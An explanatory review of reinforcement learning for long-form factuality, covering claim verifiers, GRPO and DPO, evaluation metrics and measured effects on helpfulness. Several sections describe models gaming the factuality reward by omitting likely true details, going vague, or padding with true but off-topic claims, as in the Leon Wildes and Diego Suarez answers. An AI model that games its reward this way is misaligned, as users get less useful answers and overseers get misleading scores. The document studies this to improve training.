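# Effects of long-form factuality reinforcement learning on helpfulness and other capabilities

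## Training against a claim verifier and measuring its side effects

Long-form factuality reinforcement learning trains language models to make fewer false statements in answers of a paragraph or more. Language models can write fluently even when they lack the facts, and researchers call the resulting false or unsupported statements hallucinations. A one-word answer is easy to check because it either matches the correct answer or doesn't, but a long answer usually mixes supported and unsupported claims. In *FActScore* (2023), Min, Krishna and colleagues found that biographies written by ChatGPT averaged 4.4 separate facts per sentence, and that two in five sentences combined supported facts with unsupported ones.

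Factuality training uses a claim verifier, an automatic system that splits an answer into single claims and checks each against retrieved documents. The results are turned into a numerical reward, and training makes high-reward answers more likely. But people also want answers to be relevant and reasonably complete, and they expect the same model to do algebra and write code. Whether the model keeps these abilities after factuality training is disputed.

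### One training step

*Learning to Reason for Factuality* by Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) gives the example question "What is the Bellevue Hospital Center?" Before factuality training, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, answered with a long, confident history of the hospital, with an invented founder and an invented annual number of emergency visits.

The training software first samples several answers to the question from the current model. Sampling is random, so the answers differ. A second language model then lists the claims in each answer, such as that the hospital stands on First Avenue in Manhattan. For each claim, the verifier retrieves documents from the web or a stored collection, and a language model compares the claim with them and returns a verdict. A formula turns the verdicts into a reward for the whole answer, which in the simplest case is the share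 of claims that the documents support.

This checking is slow. The original version of VeriScore, a widely used verifier, needed about two minutes per answer, so checking four answers to each of 4,000 prompts one after another would take about 22 days. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues cut the time to under five seconds per answer by running the searches and model calls in parallel. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, the other main experiment in this field, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) instead saved time by downloading up to ten web pages per prompt in advance and searching only those during training.

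The last part of the step is the update. Most recent work uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics. Older methods train a second network to predict how much reward to expect, and reinforce answers that beat the prediction. GRPO uses the average reward of the sampled group instead. For answer i out of n, the advantage is

A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_n)) / std(r_1, …, r_n)

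Suppose four answers about Bellevue receive rewards of 0.90, 0.75, 0.75 and 0.60. The mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation about 0.106, so the advantages are +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. The update makes the first answer more likely and the last one less likely, and the middle two have no effect. The advantage of an answer that is three-quarters correct therefore depends on the other answers in its group. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues leave out the division by the standard deviation, which changes the size of the update but not its direction. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 answers per question, while the two factuality experiments sampled four and eight, presumably because checking a long answer takes far more computation than checking a number.

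Every token (a word or word fragment) receives the advantage of the whole answer, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. A true sentence in the worst answer therefore becomes less likely along with the false ones. The difference between true and false sentences emerges only over many samples.

### What the KL penalty holds in place

Nothing so far stops the model from drifting into any style that happens to score well. The usual brake is a KL penalty, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities lies from another. Training then maximizes

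expected reward − β × KL(current model ‖ starting model)

where β sets the price of moving away. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the constraint: it keeps the model near the kind of text on which the reward is accurate, and it prevents a collapse into a few high-scoring answers. They also set out the known solution to this problem. The ideal trained model gives each answer a probability proportional to

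(probability under the starting model) × exp(reward / β)

If two answers start out equally likely and have rewards of 0.90 and 0.75, the first ends up about 4.5 times as likely as the second when β is 0.1, and more than three million times as likely when β is 0.01.

The formula also implies that two answers with the same reward keep the relative odds they had in the starting model. In theory, then, training changes a quality that the reward ignores only if that quality tends to rise or fall with the reward. Brevity is a likely example, since a short answer gives a model fewer chances to be wrong. But the formula covers only the prompts used in training, and training on biographies may also change how a network does algebra, because it uses the same weights for both. In practice the penalties are small. *DeepSeekMath* set β to 0.04, and Chen, Asai and colleagues used 0.001 for the larger of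 their two models and 0.003 for the smaller.

### Fresh answers or stored pairs

The procedure above is online training, because the verifier scores fresh answers from the current model. Offline training collects answers once and learns from the stored set. Its best-known form is direct preference optimization (DPO), introduced by Rafailov and colleagues. DPO uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one chosen and one rejected. It raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, measuring both against the starting model. The objective is the same reward with a KL penalty, so the main practical difference from online training is the data.

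Chen, Kulikov and colleagues built such pairs for factuality by sampling ten answers per prompt, scoring them all with VeriScore, and picking the two with the widest gap in the share of supported claims. The gap had to exceed ten percentage points. The two answers also had to be within about 10% of each other in length, because the more accurate answer is often shorter and DPO would otherwise train the model to be brief. About 3,700 pairs remained.

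The argument for online training is that stored pairs contain only the starting model's mistakes, so the verifier never checks the new ones the model makes as it changes. Evidence that online training works better is mixed. Chen, Asai and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, and found that DPO cut the share of wrong claims in long answers from 61.9% to 53.4%, while online training with a VeriScore reward cut it to 40.6%. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues found almost no difference in accuracy, with 67.8% of claims supported after DPO and 68.1% after GRPO. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) trained one model with five published methods, three online and two offline, using smaller training budgets than the originals. Neither group of methods clearly beat the untrained model.

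### Three verifiers and what they count

The FActScore verifier (Min et al.) splits a biography into "atomic facts", short statements that each contain one piece of information, and checks them against Wikipedia. SAFE (Wei et al., 2024) extends the idea to other topics. It rewrites vague claims so that they stand alone, drops those it classes as irrelevant, and checks the rest with Google Search. VeriScore (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) also uses Google Search, but it extracts only claims about events or states that a source could confirm. It skips advice, opinion and fiction.

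The extraction step can raise or lower an answer's count of "facts" by several without any change in the answer's content. Song and colleagues show that SAFE split one phrase about Longwood House into four overlapping claims, the first being that Longwood House is a place.

VeriScore's verdicts also need careful interpretation because its "unsupported" label combines claims that search results contradict with claims they neither support nor contradict. When Song and colleagues had people check 320 claims against search results, the results supported 176, contradicted 9, and were inconclusive for 135. Most of the claims counted in a hallucination rate based on VeriScore are therefore unconfirmed rather than refuted.

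With F for the number of supported claims and T for the total, the main measures of a long answer are these:

- Factual precision is F/T, and the hallucination rate is one minus that.
- Detail level is F itself. It differs from length in words, because false claims add words too.
- Recall at K is F/K, with a ceiling of 1, where K is the number of supported claims that earns full marks.
- F1@K is the harmonic mean of precision and recall at K, 2PR/(P + R), which is low whenever either part is low.
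- Coverage is the share of the content a good answer to this question should contain that the answer does contain.

The table compares three versions of a hypothetical answer about Bellevue, with K set to 20. The original makes 12 claims, 9 of them supported, and covers six of the ten points a good answer would make. The trimmed version keeps only four safe claims, and the padded version adds eleven true claims about hospitals in general.

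| Version | T | F | Precision | Recall at 20 | F1@20 | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 12 | 9 | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.6 |
| Trimmed | 4 | 4 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.3 |
| Padded | 23 | 20 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.6 |

Precision ranks the trimmed answer first, even though it contains the least information. F1@20 corrects that but ranks the padded answer first, and the padding adds nothing about Bellevue to the original answer. Only coverage separates useful content from filler. None of the three verifiers measures it, because doing so requires someone to decide beforehand what a good answer contains.

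Precision also gives every claim the same weight, so a wrong bed count lowers the score as much as a wrong city. FActScore excludes prompts that a model declines to answer, and Min and colleagues warn that a model can raise its score by declining often or by stating fewer facts.

Another problem with F1@K is that the score depends on how K is chosen. Song and colleagues set K to the median number of claims that a pool of models produces in a given domain. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) describes the same metric with the median number of supported claims, which is lower. If K were 9 instead of 20, the original answer above would score 0.86 instead of 0.56. Amatya and colleagues found in real data that using a different pool of models moved F1@K by more than 0.1 for identical answers. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues call K "semi-arbitrary" and report the detail level directly, which seems better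 for tracking side effects, provided some other measure detects padding.

### Measuring everything else

Researchers mostly measure the overall quality of an answer by a pairwise win rate. A judge, usually another language model, sees a prompt with two answers and picks the better one. The win rate is the share of prompts on which the trained model's answer wins, and 50% means parity with the comparison answer. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues compare with the starting model, so a win rate under 50% suggests that training made the answers worse. Public benchmarks compare with a fixed outside model, so only the change in win rate over training is informative. For instance, Chen, Asai and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B scored 54.7 on AlpacaEval and 18.7 on Arena-Hard before training.

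A win rate would still be 50% if half the answers became much better and half much worse. The judge can also overlook factual errors. Small prompt sets make the win rate noisy, and with 183 biographies and simple win-or-lose verdicts, its standard error is nearly four percentage points.

AlpacaEval uses 805 instructions similar to those people typed into an early chat demonstration. In its second version, GPT-4 Turbo writes the comparison answers and judges which answer is better. Judges tend to favour longer answers, so Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, added a correction. They fit a logistic regression that predicts the verdict from the model's identity, the difference in length and the instruction's difficulty, then set the length difference to zero and recompute the win rate. Telling one GPT-4 model to be concise or verbose moved its score between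 22.9% and 64.3% before the correction, and between 41.9% and 51.6% after it. Length can still affect the corrected score. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports a model whose corrected score ranged from 23% to 29% depending on the length it was told to write.

A length-controlled win rate is the fairer measure when factuality training shortens answers by removing padding, but it may hide part of a real loss when the training removes things the reader needed. Dubois and colleagues anticipated an extreme case, in which a developer deliberately cuts off weak answers, and weakened the length term to discourage it. A careful reader will want to see the raw and length-controlled win rates alongside the level of detail.

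In *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) describe Arena-Hard, a set of 500 prompts. They filtered these from 200,000 that users had sent to Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare anonymous models. A judge compares each answer with a fixed baseline model's answer on a five-point scale, then repeats the comparison with the positions swapped. The resulting model rankings agree closely with those of human voters. But the filter favours well-defined technical problems, so the benchmark contains few of the requests whose answers factuality training changes most, such as "tell me about this person".

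The remaining tests have answers that a program or a simple comparison can check.

| Test | Task | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | About 500 prompts with 25 types of checkable instruction, such as a minimum word count | The answer obeys the instructions |
| GSM8K | Grade-school word problems with several steps | The final number is right |
| Minerva | University-level quantitative problems in science and mathematics | The final answer is right |
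| BBH | Hard reasoning tasks from the BIG-bench collection | The final answer is right |
| HumanEval and MBPP | Short programming problems | The code passes its tests |
| PopQA and SimpleQA | Short factual questions | The answer matches the reference |
| GPQA | Graduate-level multiple choice in biology, chemistry and physics | The chosen option is right |
| TruthfulQA | Questions that invite common misconceptions | The answer avoids the misconception |

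On the short factual questions, "hallucination rate" instead means the share of questions the model answers wrongly. A model can lower this rate by abstaining (declining to answer or saying it does not know).

These tests are good at detecting broad damage, such as a lost ability to do arithmetic, but they rarely detect that a model's explanations have become thin or evasive. An answer can follow every instruction in an IFEval prompt and otherwise be useless, and a correct final number in GSM8K is weak evidence that the model explained it clearly.

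### What would count as a loss

Whether training can cut false claims without loss elsewhere depends partly on what counts as a loss, and the main experiments use different criteria. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues take a win rate above 50% against the starting model as showing that helpfulness has not declined. Chen, Asai and colleagues track ten benchmarks outside their hallucination tests and stop training once any of them falls by more than 10%. This rule is sensible for building a model but weaker as evidence, because it limits how large a loss the finished model is likely to show, and a 9% drop would pass. Amatya and colleagues require statistical significance, which guards against mistaking noise for change but can miss a real loss when the test set is small.

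A stricter standard would compare the trained model with its starting model. Precision should rise without reducing the number of supported, relevant claims or the coverage of the question. Win rates should not fall, with or without length control, and scores on the checkable tests should change no more than chance would explain. Answers could still get shorter by losing false claims and padding, but a model that became more accurate by omitting true information the reader asked for would fail this standard, however high its precision.

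## Why rewarding only correct claims shortens answers or moves them off topic

A model can earn a higher factuality reward by changing which claims it makes, even if it knows nothing more. How the reward is calculated determines which changes raise it.

Suppose an answer makes T claims and the verifier will support F of them on average, so that expected precision is F/T. If the model adds a claim with probability p of being true, expected precision becomes (F + p)/(T + 1). This is an increase only if p exceeds F/T, meaning the new claim is more reliable than the average claim already in the answer. Adding a claim that is 80% certain therefore lowers the expected precision of an answer that is 90% accurate, although many readers would want that claim.

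Chen, Kulikov and colleagues use a smoothed version, F/(T + 1), to avoid dividing by zero when an answer contains no claims. With this version, an extra claim helps only if p exceeds F/(T + 1), a slightly lower threshold.

Suppose a model could make up to five claims about a person, with probabilities 0.95, 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 of being correct, and it states the most likely ones first.

| Claims stated | Expected supported claims | F/T | F/(T + 1) |
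|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.950 | 0.475 |
| 2 | 1.85 | 0.925 | 0.617 |
| 3 | 2.55 | 0.850 | 0.638 |
| 4 | 3.05 | 0.763 | 0.610 |
| 5 | 3.35 | 0.670 | 0.558 |

Plain precision is highest with a single claim, and the smoothed form is highest with three. The smoothed form multiplies precision by T/(T + 1), where T is the number of claims. This factor is 0.5 for one claim, 0.75 for three and 0.98 for 45, so it penalizes very short answers heavily and has little effect on long ones.

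The model never calculates any of this. Answers without doubtful claims simply tend to score above their group's average, so the update reinforces them.

In practice, p is the chance that the verifier finds support for a claim, which can be well below the chance that the claim is true. Amatya and colleagues had two people label 300 claims against the search results. Where the two agreed, VeriScore had correctly judged 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. A reward based on VeriScore therefore discourages some true claims as well as false ones, probably those about obscure facts most of all.

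### How quickly reliability falls

The example assumes that a model's later claims are less reliable than its first ones. Zhao, Liu and colleagues tested this in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) by asking GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, for biographies of different lengths. Precision fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 90.5% at 500.

One study tested three explanations for why longer answers are less accurate, and its results supported the one that the model runs out of facts it knows well. Four hundred words split between two topics, such as early life and career, were two to three percentage points more accurate than 400 words on one. The study found no support for the idea that early errors cause later ones, since putting a false birth date in the opening sentence of a biography left the rest as accurate as before. It also found no support for the idea that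 a long text is harder to continue accurately, since a fixed section on the person's career stayed about 92.5% accurate however much text came before it.

If claims are evenly spread, the extra 400 words in the longer biographies were about 89.5% accurate. Plain precision still ranks the 100-word version higher, by four points, even though it contains only about a fifth as many true claims. Assuming eight claims per 100 words, smoothed precision reverses the ranking, with about 0.84 for the short biography and 0.88 for the long one. Whether a smoothed precision reward shortens answers therefore depends on how steeply a model's reliability drops as answers get longer. A small model asked about obscure people is closer to the five-claim example than GPT-4o was.

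Claims don't always become less reliable as answers make more of them. *AgenticFinBench* (2026), a test of AI agents on financial tasks, sorts one model's answers into four groups by how many claims they make. For this model, Kimi K3, the share of claims that the checkers could not confirm stayed between 3.6% and 4.6% in every group, presumably because an agent that looks things up isn't limited to what it remembers. But the share of answers with at least one unconfirmed claim rose from 43% to 81% as the number of claims increased. The model would therefore have little reason to be brief under a precision reward, but a strong reason under a reward that requires an error-free answer.

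### Omission, generality and digression

The simplest way to gain reward is to leave out doubtful details. *Factuality on Demand* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this deliberately by splitting a biography into facts, asking the model whether each is true, and deleting the facts with the lowest confidence until the rest reaches a target precision. Fine-tuning Mistral-7B, a small open model, on these edited texts raised the share of its biographies with no unsupported facts from zero to 23.6% when the prompt asked for full confidence. So even a small model's confidence gives some indication of which claims are weak, and omission can be selective. Omission improves an answer when the missing claims are mostly false, but makes it worse when the reader wanted a detail that was probably right.

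A model can also replace specific statements with general ones that are almost certainly true. "She worked in several countries" is safer than a list of the countries. Researchers knew that precision could be inflated this way before online factuality training became practical. In *CORE*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out that a biography of Joe Biden repeating "Biden is a human" ten times would have perfect precision. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B to write biographies full of obvious facts, and its FActScore precision rose from 54% to 83%. Even GPT-2, a far weaker model from 2019, reached 82% this way. When they counted only informative claims that did not repeat one another, Mistral's score fell to 36% and GPT-2's to under 1%.

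Jiang and colleagues trained their models to exploit the measure, so their result doesn't show whether reinforcement learning would lead to the same behavior. Chen, Asai and colleagues report that Qwen3-8B did tend to write more superficial, higher-level text after training with a VeriScore reward, though they support this with examples rather than a count. The example answer about Bellevue from Chen, Kulikov and colleagues also shows some of this, even though their reward for that model included a relevance check. The trained model dropped the invented founder and the invented number of emergency visits, and it added the hospital's street address. But it also wrote that the hospital had changed over the years, "adapting to the needs of the city", and gave both the address and the founding date twice.

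A model rewarded only for correct claims can also raise its score by adding true statements that are off topic. In an early experiment, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues asked a model "Who is Leon Wildes?" The model answered that Wildes is an immigration attorney, said that details of his work were not readily available, and offered to explain immigration law instead. It then listed many correct facts about immigration law. The answer was detailed and highly precise but contained almost nothing about Wildes, who is best known for defending John Lennon against deportation.

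In the five-claim example, suppose the model adds twenty general statements, each with a 99% chance of passing, to its three best claims about the person. The smoothed reward rises from 0.638 to 0.931. If the model then deletes the claims with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.7, the reward rises to 0.943. The filler raises the average that any further claim must exceed to increase the reward, so including a fact about the person that is 90% certain now lowers the reward.

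Amatya and colleagues got similar answers when they retrained a model with this reward but without the relevance term. When asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, the model said it had no information about him, described what garden designers do and named three famous ones. The answer earned 0.93 out of 1. When asked about Rangi Te Kanawa, the model wrote about the soprano Kiri Te Kanawa instead and earned 0.67.

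These cases show that the reward has a loophole, but the same experiment provides only weak evidence that training made the model use it more. Models also pad their answers before any factuality training. The number of supported but irrelevant claims per answer rose from about 4.0 before training to 4.8 after it on general factual questions, but fell from 1.4 to 1.1 on biographies. The run was only about a tenth as long as the original, which may have been too short for the model to learn to pad more. The counts are also rough, because a language model labeled the claims for relevance and human checkers confirmed only 55% of its "irrelevant" labels.

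### Paying for the number of supported claims

An obvious remedy for omission is to reward detail. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues tested a bonus of λ·log(1 + F), where F is the number of supported claims and λ sets the bonus's weight. Because of the logarithm, each additional supported claim adds less than the one before, but the bonus keeps growing as claims are added.

For a long answer with precision q, an extra claim now pays if p exceeds roughly

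q² / (q + λ)

When q is 0.75, the bonus lowers the minimum certainty at which a relevant fact is worth including from 0.75 to 0.74 if λ is 0.01, and to 0.66 if λ is 0.1. At the higher λ, a relevant fact that is 70% certain is worth including, so the bonus does counteract omission.

The bonus also rewards irrelevant claims. With λ at 0.1, it increases the gain from adding a filler claim that is 99% certain by more than half, to almost nine times the gain from adding the relevant fact that is 70% certain. On an obscure subject, the model soon runs out of relevant facts that are reliable, but it has a practically unlimited supply of reliable facts about immigration law or gardening. The bonus therefore encourages the model to digress, even though it also discourages omissions. A ceiling on the reward for detail, like the one in F1@K, only limits how much reward the model can gain by padding.

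The experiments of Chen, Kulikov and colleagues are consistent with this explanation. Rewarding smoothed precision alone increased the number of supported claims but brought the win rate below 50%. Adding the bonus increased the number of supported claims further but also lowered the win rate further.

### Shorter answers and lost information

A shorter answer may have lost only errors and repetition, while an answer of the same length may have had its substance replaced with filler. Word count and claim count can also move in opposite directions. Amatya and colleagues used FactAlign, a 2024 method that learns from stored answers labelled as good or bad, to train a small Google model. Average length fell from 705 to 593 words while claims per 100 words rose from 7.7 to 10.0, partly because fewer answers repeated the same sentence three or more times. However, unsupported claims increased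 faster than supported ones.

Training can also affect the total number of claims and the number of supported claims differently. The table gives averages per answer before and after training. KnowRL is a 2026 method whose reward was designed for short questions. The binary reward is given only to answers in which the verifier finds no error.

| Training | Questions | Total claims | Supported claims |
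|---|---|---|---|
| Binary reward, Chen, Asai and colleagues | Biographies | 30.0 → 13.6 | 8.8 → 8.6 |
| FactAlign's released model, tested by Amatya and colleagues | Descriptions of people, places and things | 46.0 → 45.2 | 30.5 → 32.4 |
| KnowRL, retrained by Amatya and colleagues | Biographies | 27.6 → 29.8 | 12.0 → 11.3 |
| Smoothed precision with relevance, retrained by Amatya and colleagues | General factual questions | 29.4 → 25.4 | 19.9 → 17.6 |

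The binary reward cut the number of claims by more than half, with almost no net loss of supported claims. KnowRL's answers contained more claims but less confirmed information. In the last row, supported and unsupported claims fell by similar proportions, so the answers lost detail with little gain in accuracy.

The steady count of 8.6 supported claims under the binary reward doesn't mean that the model kept the same facts. If it replaces a person's birthplace and employer with two general statements, the count stays the same but the reader learns less. Some definitions of informativeness are even less helpful. Gong and colleagues, for example, define it as the total number of facts, correct or not, so deleting an error lowers the score.

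Coverage is hard to measure for an open question because nobody has a complete list of what a good answer should contain. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats that list as something researchers can't observe directly. Some tasks provide a good substitute. A clinical note, for example, should record what the patient and doctor discussed, so it can be checked against the conversation for omissions. *Optimizing Long-Form Clinical Text Generation with Claim-Based Rewards* (2025) used GRPO with a claim-based reward to train a model to write these notes. GPT-5, acting as judge, preferred the trained model's notes to the starting model's for both completeness and brevity.

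Training for coverage alone can instead make answers longer and less accurate. This happened in *Eat Your Precision*, where Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model for meeting a list of requirements written for each medical question. Its answers became more complete, but a judge preferred them to the starting model's answers only 10.6% of the time. Ryu and colleagues then added a precision term that counts a sentence only if it is both correct and necessary. Coverage stayed about the same, answers in one comparison shrank by a factor of 2.6, and the win rate rose to 68.0%.

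## Adding a preference judge to the factuality reward

A claim verifier has no way to notice that true statements about immigration law don't answer a question about Leon Wildes. A language model that reads the question alongside the answer usually can, so Chen, Kulikov and colleagues added one to their reward as a judge. For an answer with T claims, F of them supported, the reward is

F/(T + 1) + λ·log(1 + F) + μ·J

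The first two terms are smoothed precision and the detail bonus. J is 1 if the judge prefers the answer to one from the starting model and 0 otherwise, and μ is the weight on J. The model must also write its reasoning and then its answer, each inside its own markers. A response that breaks this format scores −1 regardless of its content.

### What the judge's verdict is worth

During training, the starting model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, acts as the judge. It first answers the question itself, then compares its answer with the one from the model being trained and picks the better one. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues instruct it to ignore length and not to check facts, which the verifier already does. Using the starting model is convenient because a single prompt produces both the reference answer and the verdict. It also means the reward directly measures whether answers are getting worse than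 the starting model's.

They set μ to 0.1, so winning the comparison adds as much reward as ten percentage points of precision. Without the judge, the four Bellevue answers have rewards of 0.90, 0.75, 0.75 and 0.60. If the judge prefers only the second to the starting model's answer, the second answer's reward rises to 0.85 and the group's mean to 0.775. Without division by the standard deviation, the advantages change from +0.15, 0, 0 and −0.15 to +0.125, +0.075, −0.025 and −0.175. The two middle answers are equally accurate and had no effect on training before the judge was added. Now training reinforces the one the judge preferred and discourages the other. It still reinforces the most accurate answer most strongly, even though the judge did not prefer it to the starting model's answer.

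A weight of μ = 0.1 is too small to stop the worst padding. In the earlier example of a model with few reliable facts about a person, adding twenty general statements raised the reward from 0.638 to 0.931. Even if the judge always preferred the unpadded answer, the padded one would still score higher, 0.931 to 0.738. Reversing the order would require a μ above about 0.29.

*Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) supports this kind of arithmetic by analyzing a simple case where a model can pursue either a main reward or an auxiliary one, but not both. In the version of GRPO that Chen, Kulikov and colleagues use, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation, the model settles on whichever strategy has the higher expected reward. If the main strategy earns its reward only 30% as reliably as the auxiliary one, the main reward needs at least 3.3 times the weight. When GRPO does divide by the standard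 deviation, the threshold was about 3.9. A judge with a small weight should work better on ordinary questions, where the model knows plenty of relevant facts and gains less from filler.

### Results on six sets of factual questions

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues began with supervised fine-tuning. They showed the starting model two examples of careful reasoning, had it write ten responses to each of about 3,000 prompts, and trained it on the most precise response to each. They then trained it with GRPO on about 4,000 more prompts. Llama 4, a newer Meta model, wrote all the prompts to resemble real chatbot questions and questions from LongFact, a factuality benchmark.

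On average over six test sets, precision rose from 45.0% to 68.1% and the number of supported claims from 23.5 to 29.0. GPT-4o, the evaluation judge, preferred the trained model's answers to the starting model's 54.4% of the time. The supervised stage alone raised precision by 10.9 points but cut supported claims to 17.5. GRPO then added the other 12.2 points and raised supported claims to 29.0.

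| Test set | Prompts | Precision (%) | Supported claims | Win rate (%) | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact: questions about specific things, written by GPT-4 | 250 | 60.0 → 79.4 | 36.8 → 37.2 | 65.2 | 3.0 |
| Biography: requests for a person's biography | 183 | 25.9 → 47.1 | 10.3 → 14.8 | 59.8 | 3.6 |
| FactBench-Hard: real user prompts that tend to cause hallucinations | 532 | 53.3 → 77.1 | 28.3 → 34.3 | 52.8 | 2.2 |
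| FAVA: information-seeking questions from several sources | 141 | 48.3 → 70.3 | 30.7 → 30.8 | 51.3 | 4.2 |
| AlpacaFact: the fact-seeking part of AlpacaEval | 241 | 60.2 → 79.7 | 30.7 → 36.9 | 50.4 | 3.2 |
| Factory-Hard: difficult prompts checked by people | not given | 22.2 → 54.8 | 7.8 → 20.2 | 47.1 | unknown |

The standard errors treat each comparison as a simple win or loss, and on that basis only LongFact and Biography show a win rate clearly above 50%. The other four sets average 50.4%, which is about even. The 47.1% on Factory-Hard is weak evidence of a loss, because the set would need about 1,200 prompts to put that figure two standard errors below 50%. If Factory-Hard contains a few hundred prompts, the overall 54.4% has a standard error of roughly 1.4 points, so the average gain is probably real for this mix of questions. But much of the gain comes from LongFact, and the training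 prompts were modeled on LongFact questions.

GPT-4o's verdicts also had little to do with accuracy. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues used the same procedure to compare QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, with its non-reasoning counterpart, Qwen 2.5 32B. QwQ won 68.0% of the comparisons even though its precision was only 38.3%, compared with 51.4% for Qwen 2.5. The 54.4% win rate therefore seems to reflect relevance, completeness and style, and probably leaves out most of the benefit of having fewer errors. Someone who could spot the errors would presumably prefer the trained model more often.

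Two other features of the evaluation may inflate the trained model's win rates. Its answers grew longer during GRPO, and the win rates are not corrected for length. Training also rewarded nearly the same thing that the evaluation measured, which is whether a judge model prefers the trained model's answer to the starting model's. The evaluation used GPT-4o instead of the small Llama judge from training, so exploiting flaws specific to the Llama judge should not raise the win rates, but exploiting flaws that both judges share still could.

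The most puzzling result is on Factory-Hard, where the trained model made 12 more supported claims per answer than the starting model, which had very little knowledge of the subjects. GRPO doesn't show the model any documents about these subjects, so the model is very unlikely to have learned the extra facts during training. Either it included facts that it had previously left out, as with the street address in the Bellevue answer, or it added general statements that are easy to support. The lower win rate fits the second explanation better, but Chen, Kulikov and colleagues didn't count how many of the new claims were relevant.

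### What each part of the reward contributed

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues trained the model with different combinations of the three terms to separate their effects. The figures are averages over the six test sets.

| Reward | λ | μ | Precision (%) | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model, no training | – | – | 45.0 | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0 |
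| Precision only | 0 | 0 | 69.7 | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5 |
| Precision and detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5 | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9 |
| Precision and relevance | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1 | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4 |
| All three, small detail bonus | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1 | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8 |
| All three, large detail bonus | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0 | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7 |

Adding the judge to the precision reward raised the win rate by 10.9 points, from below parity to above it, which is a large effect for a term with such a small weight. Precision fell by only 1.6 points, and the number of supported claims per answer fell by only one.

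Rewarding precision and detail together produced the highest precision in the table and the lowest win rate, so this model would look best on the factuality measures alone. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues found that its answers contained more general statements that were correct but less relevant to the question. Adding the judge to this reward lowered precision by 7.4 points and supported claims by 5.5 per answer, so much of the apparent gain was probably padding.

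A large detail bonus mostly overrides the judge and brings the problem back. At λ = 0.1, going from 29 to 44 supported claims adds about 0.04 to the reward. If precision stays the same, the extra claims raise the expected reward unless they lower the answer's chance of winning the comparison by more than 40 percentage points. At λ = 0.01, the same claims add only 0.004, so a drop of about 4 points is enough to cancel the gain.

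The main results come from a model trained with λ, the weight on detail, set to zero, although the abstract describes a reward that combines precision, detail and relevance. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues consider a small detail bonus equally reasonable for people who want fuller answers. The model trained with that bonus has a win rate of 51.8%, which is within sampling error of 50% and not clearly different from the main model's 54.4%.

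The same experiments help explain why offline training did poorly. DPO nearly matched the main model's precision, but its win rate was only 37.8%. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues attribute the difference to both their reward and online training. However, they ranked the DPO pairs by precision alone, so the closest online equivalent is GRPO with the precision reward, which had a win rate of 43.5%. By that comparison, moving from offline to online training raises the win rate by about 6 points, and adding the judge raises it by about 11 more.

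All of these win rates come from prompts that ask for facts. AlpacaFact, for example, leaves out the roughly 560 AlpacaEval instructions that ask for something else, such as a story. The paper and its appendices include no tests of mathematics or code. The conclusion that training caused "no degradation in the model's general instruction-following capabilities" therefore goes well beyond the evidence. Two older offline methods used a broader mix of training prompts, and their developers tested helpfulness more widely.

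### Ranking factual and other prompts separately

Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) found that ordinary chat training can make a model state more false facts, and in *FLAME* they tried to fix this. They fine-tuned Llama-2 70B on human-written answers, then used DPO to improve its instruction following. The DPO model beat the fine-tuned one in 72.9% of comparisons on AlpacaEval, but false facts per biography rose from 26.8 to 35.0. When they ranked the DPO pairs by precision instead, false facts fell to 23.9, but the new model won only 40.8% of comparisons against the first DPO model.

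FLAME can take a pair of answers ranked by instruction following from any prompt, and a second pair ranked by precision from fact-seeking prompts. The fine-tuned model classifies a prompt as fact-seeking if a good answer needs factual knowledge from Wikipedia. A request for a brief history of coffee is fact-seeking, while "Tell me a story about a pig who goes to the moon" isn't. Lin and colleagues discard a precision pair if its two answers differ by more than half a point on a five-point scale of instruction following. This keeps the model from learning to sacrifice general quality for accuracy.

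They also changed the supervised stage so that, for fact-seeking prompts, the model learns from its own earlier answers instead of human ones. Human answers often contain facts that the model doesn't know, and training on them seems to teach it to state things it has no basis for. A pilot study used DPO to train Llama 2 7B to prefer answers written using retrieved documents over its own answers. Its biography precision fell from 35.7% to 23.5%, even though the preferred answers were more accurate.

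FLAME raised biography precision to 47.9%, from 42.3% with ordinary chat training. The average biography had 25.9 correct facts instead of 24.6, and 28.5 false ones instead of 35.0. FLAME's win rate against the ordinary model was 51.2% on all 805 AlpacaEval prompts, with a standard error of about 1.8 points. This is a broader test of helpfulness than the one Chen, Kulikov and colleagues used, because most of the prompts don't ask for facts. But it compares two ways of training a chat model, so it doesn't show the effect of adding factuality training to a finished one.

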